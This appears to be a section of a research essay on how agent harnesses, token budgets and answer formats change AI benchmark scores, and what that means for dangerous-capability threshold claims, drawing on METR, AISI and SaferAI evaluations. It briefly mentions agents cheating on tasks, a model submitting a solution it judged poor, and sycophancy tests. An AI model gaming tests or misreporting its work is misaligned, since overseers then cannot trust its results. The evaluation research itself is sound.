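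If model A leads in all three harnesses and the paired interval in the reference harness excludes zero, the evaluator can credit the lead to the model, at least for harnesses like these. If the lead reverses in one of them, the evaluator should report the scores separately and not claim an overall winner. The 200-task cells can only check for large reversals, since at the same rerun rate they would reliably detect only interactions of about 7 points or more.

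The design requires 5,452 attempts on a benchmark the size of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues spent an average of $2.90 per task on the Claude Code runs and $2.30 on GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the design would cost about $14,000, compared with about $3,300 for one run of each model in its native harness. Cheaper models reduce the cost a lot. Zhang and colleagues paid $216 for all 1,800 attempts in their experiment.

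The design is harder to fund for the most expensive models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, each task in its index cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes with that model. At that price, one model's half of the design would cost about $72,000, which a large laboratory can afford for a major release but many university groups can't.

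Costs also rise quickly with the number of laboratories. Testing five models in all five native harnesses and a reference harness would require 30 combinations. Testing each model only in the reference harness, its own native harness and one competitor's would require 15, and evaluators could reuse the reference runs in later comparisons as long as the tasks, limits and grader hadn't changed. An evaluator who can't afford the smaller design can still publish native results as a comparison of products, such as Claude Code running Opus 5 against Codex running GPT-6 Astra.

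## What harness effects mean for dangerous-capability claims

Developers and governments also test agents to find out whether a model could help cause serious harm, for instance by attacking computer networks, assisting with biological weapons or automating AI research. These tests compare a score with a threshold instead of another model's score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the intended rule that once a measure of risk reaches its threshold, the developer's safeguards must reach a matching threshold.

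In a dangerous-capability test, success is stronger evidence than failure. If a model completes a task in a realistic harness, at least one system can do it, however many other harnesses fail. If the model fails, the evaluator learns only that it didn't complete the task with this harness and these limits. Even an unfinished run can contain a success. In Arjmandi's coding experiment, 81 runs were stopped at the time limit, and 22 of them had already produced a working repair.

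A success needs checking too, because the agent may have looked up the answer or the grader may have made a mistake. But once the evaluator has ruled out these problems and repeated the result, the success remains evidence of the capability even if the model fails in other harnesses.

The model's ceiling is what matters for a dangerous-capability claim. It is the best attainable performance, as defined earlier, restricted to harnesses that the people who might cause the harm could use or build with their skill, time and money. Someone with an ordinary account might have only public harnesses such as Claude Code, while a government hacking unit could build its own. When the worry is automated AI research, the relevant people work for the developer and use its internal tools. The set of harnesses also grows over time, since a harness written next year can run a model whose weights are public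 today.

Unless chance or grading errors inflate it, the best score an evaluator observes is a lower bound on this ceiling. The evaluator can give each model whatever harness suits it best, since the models don't need equal treatment as they do on a leaderboard.

### From an observed score to a safety margin

To say that a model is below a threshold, an evaluator needs an upper limit on how well the model could perform. Testing alone can't supply that limit, so the evaluator has to estimate how much better the model could do with further elicitation, which is work on prompts, tools, budgets or training to bring out its best performance.

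Suppose the threshold is 50% and the best observed score is 35%. Evaluators can conclude that the model is below the threshold only if a better harness couldn't plausibly add 15 points or more. If it could add 5 points, the ceiling is about 40% and the conclusion holds. If it could add 25 points, the ceiling may be 60%, and evaluators can't rule out that the model is over the threshold.

Part of that allowance has to cover chance variation in the score. With one attempt at each of 100 tasks, a score of 35% has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 43%.

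| Plausible harness gain | Estimated ceiling | Ceiling with allowance for chance | Below the 50% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 40% | 48% | Yes |
| 10 points | 45% | 53% | Probably, but not with 95% confidence |
| 25 points | 60% | 68% | The evaluator can't say so |

With 100 tasks, the largest harness gain that still leaves the model below the threshold is therefore about 7 points, not 15. With 400 tasks, it is about 11 points.

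Repeated attempts can also raise the success rate, even in the same harness. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gives an example on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could recognize a success and keep trying would eventually solve about two-thirds of these tasks, compared with roughly half on a single attempt. Whether the higher rate counts toward the threshold depends on whether a failed attempt would have consequences for the attacker.

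Evaluators who are unsure about the harness gain can still reach a decision. Suppose they put an 80% chance on a gain of 5 points and a 20% chance on 25. If a model scores 35%, then ignoring sampling error, its ceiling is either 40% or 60%, and the chance that it exceeds a 50% threshold is 20%. If wrongly clearing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly restricting one, they should restrict it whenever that chance is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. They should therefore treat this model as over the threshold, even though they think it probably isn't.

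### METR's comparison with Claude Code and Codex

METR has tested whether well-known commercial harnesses would raise its scores. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a fitted curve predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR first tries each model on a small development set, where it chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model six times on every task in a separate, larger set, checks whether the token budget was sufficient, and reviews suspicious successes for cheating. Because METR chooses the harness on one set and scores the model on another, picking the best harness doesn't inflate the result.

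METR mostly uses two harnesses of its own. One is a simple ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action.

In February 2026, METR found no detectable advantage from running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code rather than ReAct, or GPT-5 in Codex rather than Triframe. When METR recalculated the time horizons on resampled data, Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%. Some readers had suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do much better, given how much work their developers had put into them.

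METR also looked for faults that could have held the native harnesses back. In transcripts of tasks on which they did much worse, it found that the grader had rejected some correct answers for extra spaces or line breaks, so it rescored those runs. It also suspected that Opus 4.5 needed more tokens in Claude Code, but raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the estimated horizon.

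In earlier tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also showed no major improvement when run in their native harnesses. Together, these results are good evidence that METR's scores aren't low simply because it uses plain harnesses.

METR's results with Claude Code and Codex are weaker evidence that no harness could do much better. Companies design these products mainly for use with a person who checks in on the work, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a report to a user who didn't exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompting the model not to give up early, could bring moderate gains.

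The choice between METR's two harnesses may also matter. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe, so an evaluator who used only one harness would probably have underestimated one of the models.

METR didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that may be much better at using Codex, but doubts that it would more than double the horizon. A doubling would still matter near a threshold. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth as long as its 50% horizon. As tasks become five times longer (2.32 doublings), its log odds of success fall by ln 4, or 1.39, so each doubling lowers them by about 0.6. A harness that doubled the horizon would therefore raise a 35% success rate to just under 50%, which would use up the whole margin in the example above.

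### Token budgets and the ceiling

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found larger effects from the amount of computing an agent may use. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular reran some of their private cyber tests with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

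AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If an attacker used 200 million tokens, two more doublings would raise the success rate to about 41%, if the trend continued. An evaluator can use a curve like this to set part of the margin instead of guessing it.

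Such budgets are affordable for a single attempt. AISI's runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators' expenses add up because they repeat many tasks several times. AISI and Irregular suggest looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. That is a sensible way to avoid paying for unproductive tokens, but an attacker with one valuable target might keep spending well beyond that point.

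A larger token budget helps only if the harness lets the model use it. AISI's harness compacted the record to fit long runs into the context window, and Irregular did something similar. AISI says it can't precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's. But with the same type of harness, newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so part of the gain must depend on the model.

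AISI's July 2026 follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, found that the tokens needed to solve a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human needs. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

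Giving Opus 4.5 an extra 24 million tokens, by contrast, made almost no difference in METR's evaluation. This may be because METR had already allowed 8 million tokens, whereas AISI's gains of about 25% on two public coding benchmarks came from raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million. AISI also thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On HealthBench, a test of health advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Biology questions may be more like HealthBench than like cyber tasks, but AISI's results don't cover dangerous biology.

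### Does a trend belong to models or harnesses?

Year-to-year growth in time horizons could come from better models, better harnesses or both. Better harnesses probably explain little of the growth in METR's original series. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, most of the models ran in the same METR harness, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview.

Growth is harder to interpret across METR's earlier series and its current one, Time Horizon 1.1, than within either series. METR kept its method of calculation but enlarged the task set and replaced its evaluation software, Vivaria, with Inspect. Under Vivaria it had mainly used Triframe and a harness called Modular, which it describes as very similar to ReAct. New evaluation software can shift scores even if the harness hardly changes.

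According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the enlarged task set was nearly saturated by February 2026, and METR now warns that its estimates above 16 hours on that set are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, a harness that doubled a model's horizon would add as much as about 3.6 months of progress. A difference of that size hardly affects a trend over several years, but it could determine whether a newly released model exceeds a threshold.

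Other sources of error are about as large. METR (2026) estimated in March that the mix of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The individual horizon values that threshold tests depend on are therefore less reliable than the trend.

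Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for the models than tasks of two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily after that. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a harness doubled a short horizon, an evaluator could therefore infer little about how much it could add to a long one.

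Keeping the harness and budget fixed doesn't fully solve the problem, because newer models make better use of long runs. AISI had estimated that 80% horizons on its cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. At the frontier, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the earlier rate. The low-budget trend is correct for runs of 2.5 million tokens, but using it to predict when attackers would reach a given ability would give too late a date.

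### How much more could a better harness add?

Most of the evidence for a small margin comes from programming tasks. METR found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex, and the harness swaps by Arjmandi and by Vats and Golev changed overall scores by no more than 8 points. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that success rises with harness complexity but flattens out. They present the flattening as a hypothesis for others to test, noting that mini-SWE-agent, which has a single tool, reportedly solves about 74% of SWE-bench Verified.

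On this evidence, an evaluator who has already tried several good harnesses might allow 5 to 10 points for later improvements. With a 50% threshold, the evaluator would then clear models scoring up to about 40 or 45%, before any allowance for chance. This margin isn't generous, since Liu and Han found a 14-point gap for one model on hard tasks.

Critics who expect larger gains can point to earlier models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on SWE-bench Verified in a simple harness and got about 33%. The best public harness known to use that model reached 62.2%. An evaluator who relied on the first figure would have underestimated the model's performance by 29 points. If evaluators added a safety margin of that size to measured scores, only models scoring up to about 20% would stay below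 a 50% threshold.

Several things made that gap unusually large. The simple harness stopped after 50 messages and deleted the oldest ones when it ran out of room. The best harnesses typically used more compute, and many had prompts written specifically for the benchmark. Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so the two figures may come from different versions. But attackers can also tailor a harness to their target, so at least some of the gain from tailoring should count toward the ceiling.

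Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026, both with their simple harness and with the best available elicitation:

| Benchmark | Simple harness | Best elicitation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 54% | 87% | 33 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 11 points |

They think the difference on Cybench was smaller probably because people had put far less effort into harnesses for it. Small gains from added harness work may mean that the model is near its limit or that nobody has found the right approach yet, which is the main difficulty with inferring a ceiling from them. Small gains are fairly convincing evidence of a ceiling in programming, where harnesses have had years of commercial development, but less convincing for dangerous tasks that few people have tried to build harnesses for.

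The kind of harness work matters as well as the amount. Ten variations on one prompt that all score 35% don't show much about how the model would score with different tools. The GAIA results and the automatic searches described earlier both included large gains from changing the tools or the structure of the harness. Evaluators may not be able to detect a harness fault from the scores alone, because a fault that makes every task equally harder produces the same pattern of results as a weaker model.

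The 5-to-10-point margin therefore seems reasonable for programming-like tasks when evaluators have tried several harnesses and scores no longer rise as the budget increases. For less familiar tasks, or after testing in only one simple harness, 25 to 30 points is safer. The margin should also depend on whether the developer can react later. A company that controls access to a model can retest it when a better harness appears and add safeguards, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. Stelling and colleagues say that developers should update their safeguards when outside conditions change, such as when harnesses improve, even if the model stays the same.

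### Harnesses, answer formats and measured safety

Some safety tests measure how a model tends to behave instead of what it can do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six models on four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered both directly and in three harnesses, producing 60,112 scored evaluations.

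On average, ReAct and a multi-agent harness each lowered measured safety by 0.8 points, within the 2-point limit that the study had set in advance for treating conditions as equivalent. A map-reduce harness, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. The choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

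The format of the answers mattered more. On the same sycophancy questions, measured safety was 19.6 points higher when models wrote free answers than when they picked from a list. On the bias questions it was 4.8 points higher. A smaller experiment varied the format and the harness together, using a harness that gave the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers:

| | Direct answer | Three copies combined |
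|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Free answer | 76.6% | 76.1% |

The harness changed the score by at most half a point, while switching between multiple-choice and free-form answers changed it by about 6 points. The grading also differed, with a program reading the multiple-choice answers and a language model judging the free-form ones. The 6-point gap therefore comes from how the test measures safety and doesn't show that models behave more safely when they write freely.

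A harness can also change a question's format without the evaluator noticing. The map-reduce harness usually dropped the list of possible answers when it split up a question, so the copies of the model answered as if there were no list. Of 150 questions checked, 75 had marked options, but at any one position among the copies, at most five inputs still included them. Multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge could have the same problem.

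Harness effects that are small on average can be large for particular models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's measured safety by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A harness that accounts for half a percent of the variance can therefore still move one model across a threshold. The asymmetry between success and failure also applies here. Reliably bad behavior in one realistic harness shows that a system is unsafe, but good behavior in another harness doesn't show that the model is safe everywhere.

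### What evaluators and developers disclose

A reader can judge a claim that a model is below a threshold only by knowing how hard the evaluator tried to exceed it. METR and AISI have published more of this than a single score would require:

| Tests | Harness | Budget per attempt | Effect of trying harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software and AI research | Chosen for each model on practice tasks | 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5, 16 million for GPT-5 | Native harnesses no better; four times the tokens made little difference to Opus 4.5 |
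| AISI, cyber | One type of harness, with compaction | 50 million tokens | 8% of tasks solved only above 10 million |
| Irregular, cyber | Similar compaction | 1,000 turns | Newer models kept improving |

AISI now tests frontier models with several budgets and reports how the results change. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", beyond which a larger budget no longer lets a model reach harder tasks. It notes that some organizations disclose their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, but that the practice isn't yet consistent.

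Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. These descriptions can contain mistakes that matter for comparisons. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark, but the published scores came from runs without that change.

Some system cards also include outside reviews, such as METR's (2026) review of Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. METR used the model through a public-style API and received some information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the text before METR approved it. METR judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this conclusion mainly on one model-training task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with a questionnaire and an interview with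 a researcher.

One strong result can support a claim that a model has improved. METR's other conclusion, that the model probably can't fully automate AI research, is harder to support this way, because Anthropic's own staff, using Anthropic's harnesses, are best placed to attempt it. METR said it was uncertain on this point.

METR had much more access for a separate review of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't check the reasoning themselves.

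Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks in which 12 companies set out their thresholds and tests. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The median for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers thresholds, was 17%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion in that part would have scored only 39%. The grades cover written commitments, not how well companies carry them out, and some frameworks have probably changed since 2025.

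They also recommend that thresholds include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. OpenAI's framework reflects part of this reasoning by treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. That principle doesn't determine the size of the margin, but an evaluator could state it along with the result. In the example above, the evaluator would report that the model scored 35% on 100 tasks in the best harness tried, and that it is below the 50% threshold if further elicitation adds no more than 7 points. A reader who expects a gain of 25 points could then reject the conclusion without disputing the test.
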